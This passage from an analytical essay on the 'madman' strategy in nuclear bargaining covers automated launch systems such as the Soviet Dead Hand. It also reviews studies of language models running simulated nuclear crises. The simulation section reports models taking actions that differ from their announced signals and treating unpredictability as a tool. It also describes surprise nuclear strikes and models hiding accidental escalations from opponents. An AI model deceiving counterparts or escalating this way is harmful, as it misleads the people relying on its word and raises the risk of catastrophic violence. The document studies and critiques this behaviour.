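The last row shows that leaders with strong reputations for madness fought back less often than others, which is odd if they were really mad, because a madman should be especially willing to fight back. Perhaps opponents challenged these leaders when they were in no position to respond. Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 most influential observations in the deterrence test. No single observation was influential enough to cause concern, but much of the information about strong reputations comes from a few notorious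 leaders.

An early LSE account of the research (2017) reported that perceived madmen start and attract more disputes. The corrected results support the claim about attracting disputes better than the claim about starting them. Leaders with higher madness scores start more disputes, but the difference is not clear when McManus sorts leaders into those with slight and strong reputations for madness.

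### When a slight reputation helps

McManus expected a reputation for madness to hurt powerful leaders more, because a powerful madman's promise to stop is harder to trust. The corrected results support this in disputes that had already begun. The next table again starts from a 42% chance of resistance and applies her estimates for leaders with different shares of the two countries' combined military capabilities.

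| Share held by the country that starts the dispute | No madness reputation | Slight | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 15% | 38% |
| 50% | 42% | 26% | 53% |
| 80% | 42% | 39% | 68% |

A slight reputation for madness reduces resistance reliably only when the leader's country has less than about 40% of the combined capabilities. A strong reputation becomes more harmful as the leader's power grows.

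That result fits an analogy in *Why Trump's madman act doesn't work*, from the MIT Center for International Studies. It puts the drunk driver from the game of chicken in the smaller car, where he would come off worse in a crash. Recklessness can make up for that weakness, but a driver in the larger car, as the United States nearly always is, already has an advantage and needs the act less.

But the weak leaders who gain most from a slight reputation for madness when they make threats also lose most from it when others consider threatening them, and they cannot easily get the benefit without the harm. For a weak country facing an opponent with 80% of the two countries' combined capabilities, McManus's estimates imply that a slight reputation for madness raises the yearly risk of a dispute from 0.7% to about 1.9%.

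Another researcher used McManus's measures to study nonaggression pacts, in which states promise not to attack each other. Strong reputations for madness significantly affected whether these pacts formed, but moderate ones did not, and the effect was weaker for countries far from the leader's own. Neighbours may want a formal assurance from a leader who frightens them, and the leader may want a pact to escape isolation or improve his reputation.

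A nonaggression pact with a neighbour isn't necessarily a success for the madman strategy, because both sides give up the option of attacking, and a leader who signs to repair his reputation is making a concession because of his earlier behaviour. The pact also may not solve the assurance problem. Hitler signed nonaggression pacts with Poland in 1934 and the Soviet Union in 1939, and invaded both.

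### Leaders choose when to act mad

All these statistics compare leaders with a reputation for madness to leaders without one, and the two groups may face different problems. If leaders turn to wild threats only when ordinary ones have failed, the strategy could look harmful even if it helped.

Suppose ordinary threats succeed 60% of the time in easy crises and 20% in hard ones, and acting mad always adds ten percentage points. If leaders act mad in every hard crisis and no easy ones, they succeed 30% of the time when they act mad and 60% when they don't. Anyone who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that acting mad halves the chance of success. If leaders instead save their wildest threats for opponents who were about to give in, the same comparison can make acting mad look more effective than it is.

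McManus reduces this problem by accounting for power, distance, recent disputes and other factors, but she cannot observe everything that leaders know about a crisis. Newspapers may also call a leader mad because governments preparing to confront him describe him that way. When she leaves out quotations, the harm to deterrence remains, but it is no longer statistically clear that strongly "mad" leaders who start disputes meet greater resistance.

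Her data also measure reputation rather than intent. They group leaders whom journalists considered truly irrational with any who were pretending, so a poor average result does not prove that skilled pretence fails. The crisis data also omit private threats that succeed so quickly that no public dispute occurs.

### Gains abroad and costs at home

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher randomly assigns each participant a description of a leader. Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments for *Madman or Mad Genius?* and found that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but also significantly harms the leader at home, which may cancel those advantages. He regards this as clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier research had found.

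Even a small loss of support at home can outweigh what a leader gains by appearing mad. In the game of chicken, winning is worth 20 more than backing down. If appearing mad makes the target five percentage points more likely to concede, a threatener who would otherwise back down gains only 0.05 × 20 = 1. A leader who would lose more than that at home does better to appear sane.

Domestic opposition can also weaken the threat itself. A target that expects voters, legislators or officials to restrain a leader has less reason to fear him, however wild he seems. In October 1969, for example, the demonstrations helped persuade Nixon not to attack, and Hanoi knew about them. But political damage at home can also make a leader's show of madness more convincing, as can any other sacrifice he makes to appear mad.

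Schwartz's experiments are better than historical comparisons at isolating the effect of perceived madness. They are less informative about how a government would react in a real nuclear crisis, because survey respondents lose nothing if standing firm turns out to be a mistake. Respondents can also be told that a leader seems mad, whereas an opponent in a real crisis has to judge this from the leader's behaviour, knowing that it may be an act.

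## Handing the threat to a machine

A leader who cannot make opponents doubt his sanity can instead give the decision to a general, a manager or a machine that would carry out a threat he himself would not. The target then has to consider what that agent will do. Economists call this strategic delegation, and they worked out the theory for ordinary businesses.

### Why an owner might want an aggressive manager

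*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* explains that a player who hands a game to an agent with irreversible instructions has in effect committed himself to those instructions, a tactic in Schelling's tradition. *Managerial delegation theory revisited* credits three works with applying this tactic to firms: John Vickers (1985), Steven Sklivas (1987), and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987). All three explain why an owner who wants only profit may prefer a manager who wants something else.

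*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models two competing firms, each with an owner and a manager. Each owner first decides how much their manager's pay will depend on profit and how much on sales revenue. The managers then see each other's contracts and choose how much to produce.

Suppose both firms make the same product at a cost of 40 per unit, and the market price is 160 minus their total output. The first owner can reward his manager for profit alone, or for a mix that is one quarter profit and three quarters sales revenue. Under the second contract, the manager counts only a quarter of the production costs, so he behaves as if each unit cost 10.

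| First manager's contract | First firm's output | Second firm's output | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 40 | 40 | 80 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Mostly sales | 60 | 30 | 70 | 1,800 | 900 |

The first owner earns 200 more with a manager who isn't trying to maximise profit. The second manager sees that his rival will flood the market, and the best he can do is to cut his own output. (If both owners choose their contracts this way, each earns only 1,152.)

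The result reverses when firms sell slightly different products and compete on price. Fershtman and Judd find that an owner then wants a manager who keeps prices high and sales low, because the rival will respond by raising its own prices. An aggressive agent is therefore useful only against an opponent who retreats from aggression. In the game of chicken, the target retreats if it believes the threat and can still swerve. But the same agent would be a liability against a government that responds to a frightening opponent by arming itself or striking first.

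### Why the appointment must be visible and hard to reverse

An aggressive manager helps his owner only if the rival knows he is aggressive. In the example, a rival manager who expects ordinary competition produces 40. The aggressive manager then produces 55, the price falls to 65 and his owner earns 1,375, which is 225 less than he would have earned with an ordinary manager.

An owner whose contracts are secret has no reason to write an aggressive one, and a rival has no reason to believe him if he claims he has. Katz (1991) argues in *Game-Playing Agents* that secret contracts cannot work as commitments if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems between owner and agent, and if the two have the same preferences over income and effort. He adds that these conditions typically do not hold. When they don't, terms that an owner writes for other reasons, such as sharing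 risk with the agent, may also commit the agent.

The owner must also be unable to change his mind. Once the rival has cut its output to 30, the owner would like to go back quietly to the ordinary contract. His manager would then produce 45 and earn him 2,025. A rival that expects this will not cut its output. Fershtman and Judd avoid the problem by assuming that owners rarely alter contracts, and they note that every owner wants his own manager's incentives to be common knowledge.

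The same conditions apply in the game of chicken. Suppose the owner of a car hires a driver who would rather crash than be humiliated by giving way. A target that knows this will swerve, and the owner gains 10. But if the owner is in the passenger seat and can grab the wheel, he will do so at the last moment, because he loses 10 by giving way and 100 in a crash. The driver's willingness to crash then gives the target no reason to swerve.

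A human agent may also lose his nerve, which is the main reason a machine is attractive. A computer that launches missiles when its sensors report an attack will do so even if the result is suicidal, unless its programmers designed it to take that into account.

### From the doomsday machine to the Dead Hand

Herman Kahn took this reasoning to its limit in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. He imagined a doomsday machine, a computer that would destroy all human life if its sensors detected a Soviet attack. No threat could be more frightening or more certain, but Kahn rejected it because a failure would kill too many people, and kill them too automatically.

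Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* added the problem of secrecy. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that cannot be switched off. Days before the Soviets plan to announce it, an American general orders an attack. The machine might have deterred him if he had known about it.

The Soviet Union built a similar system, called Perimeter and nicknamed Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes it as semi-autonomous. Once someone had activated it, it monitored radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found that the communications link to the leadership was no longer working, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

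In this account, people still made two decisions. Soviet leaders decided whether to activate the system, which they meant to do only if they feared losing control of their forces, and the official in the bunker decided whether to launch. Some descriptions leave out the official. In War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, the loss of contact leads to the launch of special missiles, which transmit authorisation codes to the remaining nuclear forces.

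The official made less difference to an American planner than one might expect. Even a 50% chance that the official would fire back after living through a nuclear attack was far above a critical risk of 18%. Perimeter mostly moved the decision from leaders who might be dead to someone who was probably alive. Several American presidents did something similar when they delegated launch authority to military commanders.

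The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter when it entered service. If the system was meant to deter the United States from killing the Soviet leadership in a first strike, secrecy defeated the purpose. But it may also have been meant to reassure Soviet leaders, which it could do even if the United States did not know it existed. A leader who trusts that his forces will retaliate after his death can wait to see whether a warning of attack is real instead of launching at once.

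Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear deterrence, write that once the United States learned of Perimeter, it signalled through its nuclear doctrine that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. If they are right, the system influenced American policy only after its existence became known. Perimeter may still exist. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, published by Reader Supported News, reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty".

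### The proposal for an American dead hand

People make two arguments for giving a threat to a machine. One is that the machine makes retaliation certain. The other is that it might go off by mistake, and that this danger will frighten the target into conceding. Only the second argument involves unpredictability.

In *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin proposed an American system that would make retaliation certain. They worried that the time to decide on a response was shrinking. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, but a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one about 15. They quoted a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave only six minutes. Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each type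 of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose the matching response and direct American forces to carry it out.

They considered three alternatives. The United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack, adopt a policy of striking first on strategic warning, or place its own weapons close enough to its adversaries to shorten their decision time too. They found drawbacks in all three, but admitted that AI's failures were numerous and did not insist that their own option was the right one. *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared the idea to the film *Dr. Strangelove*. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) conceded that most of the interest in the article had been critical, and explained that its title was meant to attract readers to a neglected topic.

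Their later article in War on the Rocks describes two modes. In manual mode, the system would analyse warnings faster than the current system does and show the president the response he had chosen in advance for the most similar scenario. In a crisis, he could switch it to automatic and tell the adversary he had done so. Several algorithms of different design would check each piece of data, and a person would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

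This proposal is a form of commitment, and it includes the announcement that commitment requires. It would work best if the adversary could predict exactly what the system would do. The threat it supports is already largely credible, since few people doubt that the United States would want to retaliate for a nuclear attack on its own cities. An attacker might doubt, though, that anyone would be left to give the order. The proposal therefore addresses the ability to retaliate, much of which missile submarines hidden at sea already provide. It does little for threats that a sane leader could carry out but would not want to, which are the ones that chance and madness were supposed to make credible.

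### A machine that also fires by mistake

As with any accidental punishment, a machine's mistakes reduce the value of its threat. Suppose a machine in the game of chicken is certain to punish defiance, so the target concedes, but has a probability *f* of firing anyway. Its owner expects

10(1 − *f*) − 100*f* = 10 − 110*f*.

If the two sides could agree on a compromise worth 0 to each, the machine is better for its owner only if *f* is below 10/110, or about 9%. If the owner's only alternative is to give way and lose 10, the machine is better for *f* up to 18%. Both limits fall steeply if the disaster is worse. The last column of the table shows the machine's value when its owner loses 1,000 in a disaster instead of 100.

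| Chance of firing by mistake | Value if disaster costs 100 | Value if disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 8.9 | −0.1 |
| 5% | 4.5 | −40.5 |
| 10% | −1.0 | −91.0 |
| 20% | −12.0 | −192.0 |

The risk also depends on how long the machine stays on. If it has a 0.1% chance of a false launch each day, it reaches the 9% limit after about 95 days. For a disaster with a loss of 1,000, the limit is just under 1%, and the machine reaches it in about ten days. This is a good reason to activate such a system only in an emergency, as Soviet leaders apparently intended and as Lowther and McGiffin propose. But an emergency is also when sensors are most likely to pick up something alarming.

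An owner cannot easily measure *f*. To be 95% confident that it is below 1% per crisis, he would need about 300 realistic trials without a false launch. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that there is very little real data on nuclear war for training or testing an AI system. They also warn that an enemy, or a third party that wanted a war, could hack the system.

The best-known near miss happened on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported several American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. According to an article in War on the Rocks, he was suspicious because the system reported so few missiles and ground radars had not picked them up.

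A defender of automation can reply that a well-designed machine would not have raised the alarm in 1983 either. Lowther and McGiffin note that the United States already confirms missile launches with both infrared satellites and long-range radar, and a rule that required both would have rejected the 1983 warning. But they want automation partly because new cruise missiles can avoid radar. A machine that waits for radar confirmation may miss these missiles, but without that requirement it loses the safeguard that would have worked in Petrov's case.

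### Can the mistakes themselves be useful?

The mistakes are bad for the owner, but a supporter of brinkmanship might say that they also put pressure on the target, who fears them too.

That is true only if the mistakes become less likely when the target complies. If the machine is just as likely to fire by accident whether the target complies or not, the target has no reason to concede, just as it has no reason to concede to a madman who would strike anyway. If the machine never fires after the target complies, the chance that it fires after defiance must be at least 18% for the threat to work, as before. If it fires 10% of the time after the target complies, that chance must be at least about 26%.

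The owner could make compliance safer by keeping the machine on during the dispute and turning it off as soon as the target gives way. The target would then face a daily risk that it could end by conceding, as with Schelling's black box. But if the owner can turn the machine off after a concession, he can probably also turn it off after a refusal, and a target that knows this may wait for him to do so. He needs a switch that works only when the target has complied. A program could contain such a rule, but having to identify compliance correctly would add another possible source of error.

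Even then, an owner who wants a daily risk would do better with a reliable machine with a built-in lottery, because he could choose the odds.

### How people react to an automated threat

No government has openly used an automated nuclear launch system to demand a concession, so there are no historical cases to study. Instead, Joshua Schwartz, whose survey experiments on madness were described earlier, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz ran three experiments in Britain.

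Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns that he will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision himself. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected such an attack, with the final decision left to a computer. British and American intelligence agencies confirm the order in both versions, and in the automated one they also confirm that the system is on.

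The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and was a harder test because it left out the sentence about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The third used the same wording with 117 members of parliament in October 2024. Each MP read both versions in random order, whereas members of the public read only one. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control. The exact percentages for MPs come from an earlier version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), *Out of the Loop*.

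| | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the red line | 12.3 points higher | higher | no clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing the red line | lower | no clear difference | about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | over 13 points higher | higher | no clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

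In the first experiment, 20% of participants strongly opposed crossing the red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Overall support for crossing it was still between 42% and 47%. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make people feel more threatened by Russia, more willing to pay for defence and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. They found no significant differences, possibly because any explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, pushed these attitudes close to their limits.

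The 2025 version also included a vaguer warning, in which Putin told NATO not to attack but did not mention nuclear weapons. Among MPs, replacing this warning with an explicit threat under Putin's control reduced support for crossing the red line, measured on a seven-point scale, about twice as much as then automating the threat. In the first public experiment, explicit threats of either kind cut support from 54% to 45%. A leader could therefore get much of the effect by stating the threat plainly and keeping control of the weapons.

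### Why did the MPs become more cautious?

The MPs became less willing to defy the threat but no more convinced that Russia would carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for this puzzling result.

One possible explanation is that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, since the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. They may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome even though their best guess of its probability had not changed. In the simple model, the extra uncertainty would make no difference. A target that is sure the risk is 39% expects the same payoff as one that thinks it is equally likely to be 9% or 69%. But people often dislike unknown odds. Ellsberg became famous among economists for arguing in a 1961 paper that many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when they have no reason to think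 the unknown odds are worse.

If this explanation is correct, the result is some of the best evidence for unpredictable machines, because the uncertainty itself would put pressure on the target. But the experiment did not measure how confident the MPs were in their estimates. The machine in the story also followed a simple published rule, so we can learn little from the result about one that behaves erratically.

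The other explanation is that an automated threat gives politicians a better excuse for backing down. An MP could tell voters that it was the only sensible response to an unprecedented danger. In the game of chicken, if the excuse cuts the target's loss for conceding from 10 to 5, the target's critical risk falls from 18% to about 14%. Automation would then work by making it easier to give in, but the excuse might become less convincing if such threats became common.

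A third possibility is that the difference arose by chance. Nine points among 117 MPs is about ten people, and the same measure did not change significantly in the larger second experiment.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the public's fear of accidents could help the threatener, because a target that is afraid of an accident may prefer to back down. But they asked about accidental use even if NATO did not cross the red line, a danger that backing down would not remove. With the payoffs from the game of chicken, an extra 12.3 points of risk after defiance makes holding out worse by 13.5, while an extra 13 points after compliance makes conceding worse by 11.7. The target's reason to concede therefore grows by less than 2. This may partly explain why automation changed people's beliefs about nuclear use more reliably than their willingness to give way.

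### Would anyone believe that the machine is on?

In the experiments, intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was active, which removed what may be the hardest problem for a real threatener, convincing the opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that leaders may be very reluctant to give up control, and that opponents know this. They suggest that a government could make its claim more convincing by demonstrating the system, announcing it publicly so that retreat would be embarrassing, or sending private messages. It might also stay deliberately vague.

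If a sane leader would never carry out the threat himself, a target in the game of chicken should concede if it sees at least an 18% chance that the machine is real and active. But any leader can claim to have switched on a machine, just as any leader can act mad, and the target should no longer concede once there are more than about four and a half bluffers for every real machine.

An opponent could in principle inspect a machine, which gives it one advantage over a madman. But a government would be unlikely to let an enemy examine its nuclear command system, since the enemy might learn how to disable it. Schwartz and Horowitz's 2025 version describes war games by other researchers in which some players had a cyber weapon that could attack the other side's nuclear command system. Many used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups that had the weapon also launched a nuclear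 attack.

Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation, which they call extremely dangerous because it could raise the risk of nuclear war and because reducing human control over such weapons is ethically problematic. They advise governments to prepare for adversaries who might be tempted by the extra leverage. They also think this temptation is somewhat limited, because they found no effect on credibility among MPs.

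### Promises to keep people in control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. By January 2026, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France had made some public commitment of this kind, but Russia had not.

In the United States, only the president can authorise a nuclear launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. In December 2024, Congress passed a defence act with a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out the president's decision. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, but it is not legally binding, and several nuclear-armed states voted against it.

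If governments keep these promises, they cannot threaten to let a computer start a nuclear war. That would rule out the automated threat in the British experiments, although the threat there came from Russia, which has made no such promise. It is less clear whether the promises rule out the American dead hand. Lowther and McGiffin could argue that a president who chooses his responses in advance and switches the system to automatic has made a human decision. But the machine would still have to determine whether an attack was under way and select the response, and no person would have to act before the launch. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 act's policy.

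The promises are also hard to check, because a government could change its software without anyone outside noticing. They may still make an automated threat less believable, since a target that thinks the threatener has kept its word will assume that a person is still in charge.

Governments that give up automated launch lose less than it might seem, because they can still retaliate for an attack, state their threats plainly, put forces on alert to raise the risk of an accident, and delegate launch authority to human commanders. The promises also don't cover non-nuclear bargaining, where an AI agent could threaten to cancel a contract or start a price war.

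They also leave governments free to use AI for early warning and advice. War on the Rocks argues that having a person in the loop is not enough, and research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's conclusions too much, supports the concern. A president with six minutes to decide might formally control the launch while relying on an AI system for both an account of what is happening and advice on how to respond. The system's behavior in a crisis would then matter a great deal, even if it could never fire a missile itself.

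## AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Militaries already use AI systems for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support. Researchers can study how such systems might behave in a crisis by putting language models in charge of simulated countries. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) did this in a tournament with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The tournament is unusually relevant because Gemini repeatedly described its own unpredictability as a strategy, and random accidents could escalate a crisis against a player's wishes.

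### How the tournament worked

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran 21 games. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total, and the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

In each game, two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and a cautious young president. State Beta had 347 warheads, a much larger army and a leader whom the briefing described as unpredictable. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn maximum. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won.

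On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced a signal, which stated what it intended to do, and privately chose an action, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and neither saw the other's signal until both had acted, so a signal could not influence the opponent until the next turn.

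Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything more severe, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would replace that choice with an action one to three steps higher on the list. The simulation notified that model that the change was unintended, but showed its opponent only the resulting action.

### Gemini's reputation for unpredictability

During one game, Gemini wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." It treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. It also claimed to be calculating coldly while acting unpredictably, much as Nixon had hoped to do.

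| | Gemini | Claude | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 50% | 72% | 75% |
| Action was more severe than the signal | 24% | 18% | 10% |
| Action was less severe than the signal | 26% | 11% | 15% |
| Opponents' assessments that rated its signals highly credible | 21% | 51% | 52% |
| Opponents' assessments that rated its resolve highly credible | 26% | 46% | 51% |
| Wins against other models | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

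Gemini took milder action than it had announced slightly more often than it took stronger action, so its opponents had little reason to believe its threats. An opponent considering giving way would have had equally little reason to trust its signals of restraint.

Gemini won three of its six games against GPT-5.2 and only one of six against Claude. In one of its losses to Claude, it described its reputation as a tool. Twelve games are too few to show that unpredictability caused its losses, since a player with an even chance in every game would win four or fewer about 19% of the time. But the results don't suggest that unpredictability helped.

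The briefing also makes it hard to tell how much of the strategy was Gemini's own. Any model that played State Beta read that its leader kept adversaries guessing and made decisions in a style that was "intuitive with bravado", a phrase Gemini repeated in its reasoning. Payne illustrates Gemini's approach with a passage about keeping opponents guessing, but according to his footnote, the passage came from a game in which Claude played against itself.

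Gemini's opponents could also have been repeating their briefing. On the third turn of one game, GPT-5.2 described Gemini's leadership as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. Payne says that such judgements emerged organically, but State Alpha's intelligence assessment had described Beta's leader in almost the same words.

The briefing can't fully explain Gemini's behavior. Each model played both sides in several games, so GPT-5.2 was sometimes given the same description of itself, yet it never treated unpredictability as a strategy. Gemini was more inclined to adopt the role, though the role came from the briefing.

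### Reliable threats and surprise attacks

Claude won more games than Gemini, and its deception followed a much more regular pattern. When it took actions low on the list, it matched its signals 84% of the time. For actions from a nuclear demonstration to a limited nuclear strike, it went further than it had signaled 70% of the time and did less only 3% of the time. For actions above that range, it went further 60% of the time and never did less.

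An opponent could therefore have treated Claude's nuclear signals as a minimum. The models could see their opponent's last five signals and actions, but Payne found that they failed to adapt. Some of the gap between Claude's signals and actions may have come from accidents, which raise an action above its signal without any intent to deceive. Either way, Claude's actions consistently exceeded its threats, which is more useful to a threatener than Gemini's pattern of sometimes exceeding its threats and sometimes falling short of them.

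GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when there was a deadline. It usually showed restraint in its four open-ended games against other models and lost all of them, but it won six of eight games with deadlines. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every deadline game, compared with 17% of open-ended ones.

In one game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a record of restraint. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19 it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident escalated to all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would not use nuclear weapons and had dismissed its warnings as a bluff.

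Payne presents this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for not following through, but his log of the turn suggests a simpler explanation. GPT-5.2 signalled the same tactical strikes that it chose. Gemini could not read the signal in time, and the accident rule caused the difference between what GPT-5.2 announced and what happened.

A surprise attack also isn't a successful threat. Information about how GPT-5.2 behaved near a deadline might have given Gemini a reason to back down. Without it, Gemini held out, and GPT-5.2 had to attack to win. Surprise can still help an attacker in a contest over territory, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

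An owner who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would also have expected restraint, and might have failed to predict its behaviour, as Gemini did. Tests under both conditions would have made that behaviour fairly predictable.

### What the accidents did

The accident rule comes close to Schelling's picture of a slope that gets steeper towards the edge. Suppose an accident has a 10% chance of happening and is equally likely to raise the model's choice by one, two or three steps. A model that chooses several tactical strikes then has about a 3% chance of causing all-out war. The chance is about 7% if it goes one step higher and threatens the enemy's cities, and 10% if it goes one step higher again and issues a final nuclear warning.

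Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games (86%), on 46 turns in all. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited the models to consider doing so. GPT-5.2 wrote after one accident that it had opened a "'madman' window", because the opponent might now expect it to escalate unpredictably. Gemini, playing against itself, planned to use the same perception to secure its territorial gains. Claude once expressed concern that an accident had instead revealed its reluctance to escalate on purpose.

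Opponents generally took accidents for deliberate aggression. For example, after an accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude was consistently biased towards escalation. Schelling's argument depends on a shared danger, which a model misses when it mistakes its opponent's accidents for deliberate moves.

Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them by accident. In those two, GPT-5.2 had chosen less severe actions, tactical strikes in one and a final warning in the other. In the third, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war on turn 4. According to that game's briefing, the side that struck first would probably survive.

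*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a LessWrong post, criticises the accident rule because accidents only made actions more severe, and only after a model had reached the nuclear part of the list. It also objects that some of Payne's totals count these accidents as the models' own behaviour, and that he cites GPT-5.2's accidental wars as evidence that it was willing to start one. The objection is fair, although Payne also clearly states that GPT-5.2 chose neither war. A rule that only escalates reasonably models Schelling's hazard, but it exaggerates how aggressive the models were.

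### Did nuclear threats make opponents back down?

Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn. In the paper, this figure covers everything from nuclear signalling upwards, but Payne's own summary, King's College London's *Shall we play a game* (2026), and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) both apply it to the use of nuclear weapons. For tactical nuclear use and above, the paper's main text gives 18% and its appendix gives 14%, or 4 of 28 cases. Of those 28 cases, opponents de-escalated in one of Gemini's nine, one of Claude's twelve and two of GPT-5.2's seven.

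"De-escalated" here means only that the opponent's next action was less severe. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, and models chose this 45 times.

The 25% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents eased off after conventional attacks. If they did so equally often, the nuclear actions added nothing.

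Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", which the madman strategy is meant to support, give a more direct test. Payne counted 285 of them, and opponents de-escalated after 27%. GPT-5.2 made 241 and Claude made 34. Gemini, the model that talked most about being a madman, made only ten, and Payne's success rates for the other two models imply that at most three of those worked.

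### What the rules rewarded

The tournament had no penalty comparable to the collision in the game of chicken. The side that took the more severe action usually gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but mutual destruction occurred only if both chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn.

A sane player therefore often had good reason to escalate and could make believable threats without relying on chance or madness. A losing player also had little reason to concede, since conceding brought defeat closer, while escalating further might prevent it. Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling and suggests that training may have made them hard for the models to choose. The scoring is at least as likely an explanation, and players in several scenarios were also warned that backing down would bring disaster.

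The prompts may also have shaped the models' reasoning. They asked each model to judge its own self-awareness, assess how well its opponent judged credibility, and justify its action in light of its forecast, so some of what the models wrote about reputation was a response to these questions. Payne acknowledges that the models' explanations may not be the real causes of their choices, although he had them write most of their reasoning before they acted.

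He also accepts that 21 games are too few for much statistical confidence, and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested, as they since have. The models faced no real consequences for their choices. When the study appeared, Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that it had not been peer-reviewed.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games between language models provide data about the models, not about people. Panda and Reddie aren't surprised that the models escalate, because the strategic writing in their training data is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments' public statements exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also finds that such abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation.

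This criticism matters less here than it does for claims about human crises, because someone choosing an AI agent needs data about the models. The point about training data is more troubling. Payne notes that Gemini's remarks about the uses of seeming mad resemble Schelling's, and a model can reproduce a well-known argument without any basis for predicting whether the strategy will work against its current opponent.

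Another wargame had a different result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war over several turns. This surprised League and Dawson, who then raised the stakes. Their game wasn't a repeat of Payne's, so the models, the rules or the scenario might explain the difference. Still, the two results suggest that an owner cannot infer how a model will act in one crisis from how it acted in another.

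### When the same question gets different answers

Earlier studies had found that language models behaved erratically in military simulations. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run simulated nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers. That is only one model, but its erratic behaviour looks more like the result of a lack of this training than a bargaining strategy.

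Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five older models to advise an American president in a crisis over Taiwan. In each simulation, they collected 20 free-form answers to the same prompt and scored how much each pair differed, with 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones.

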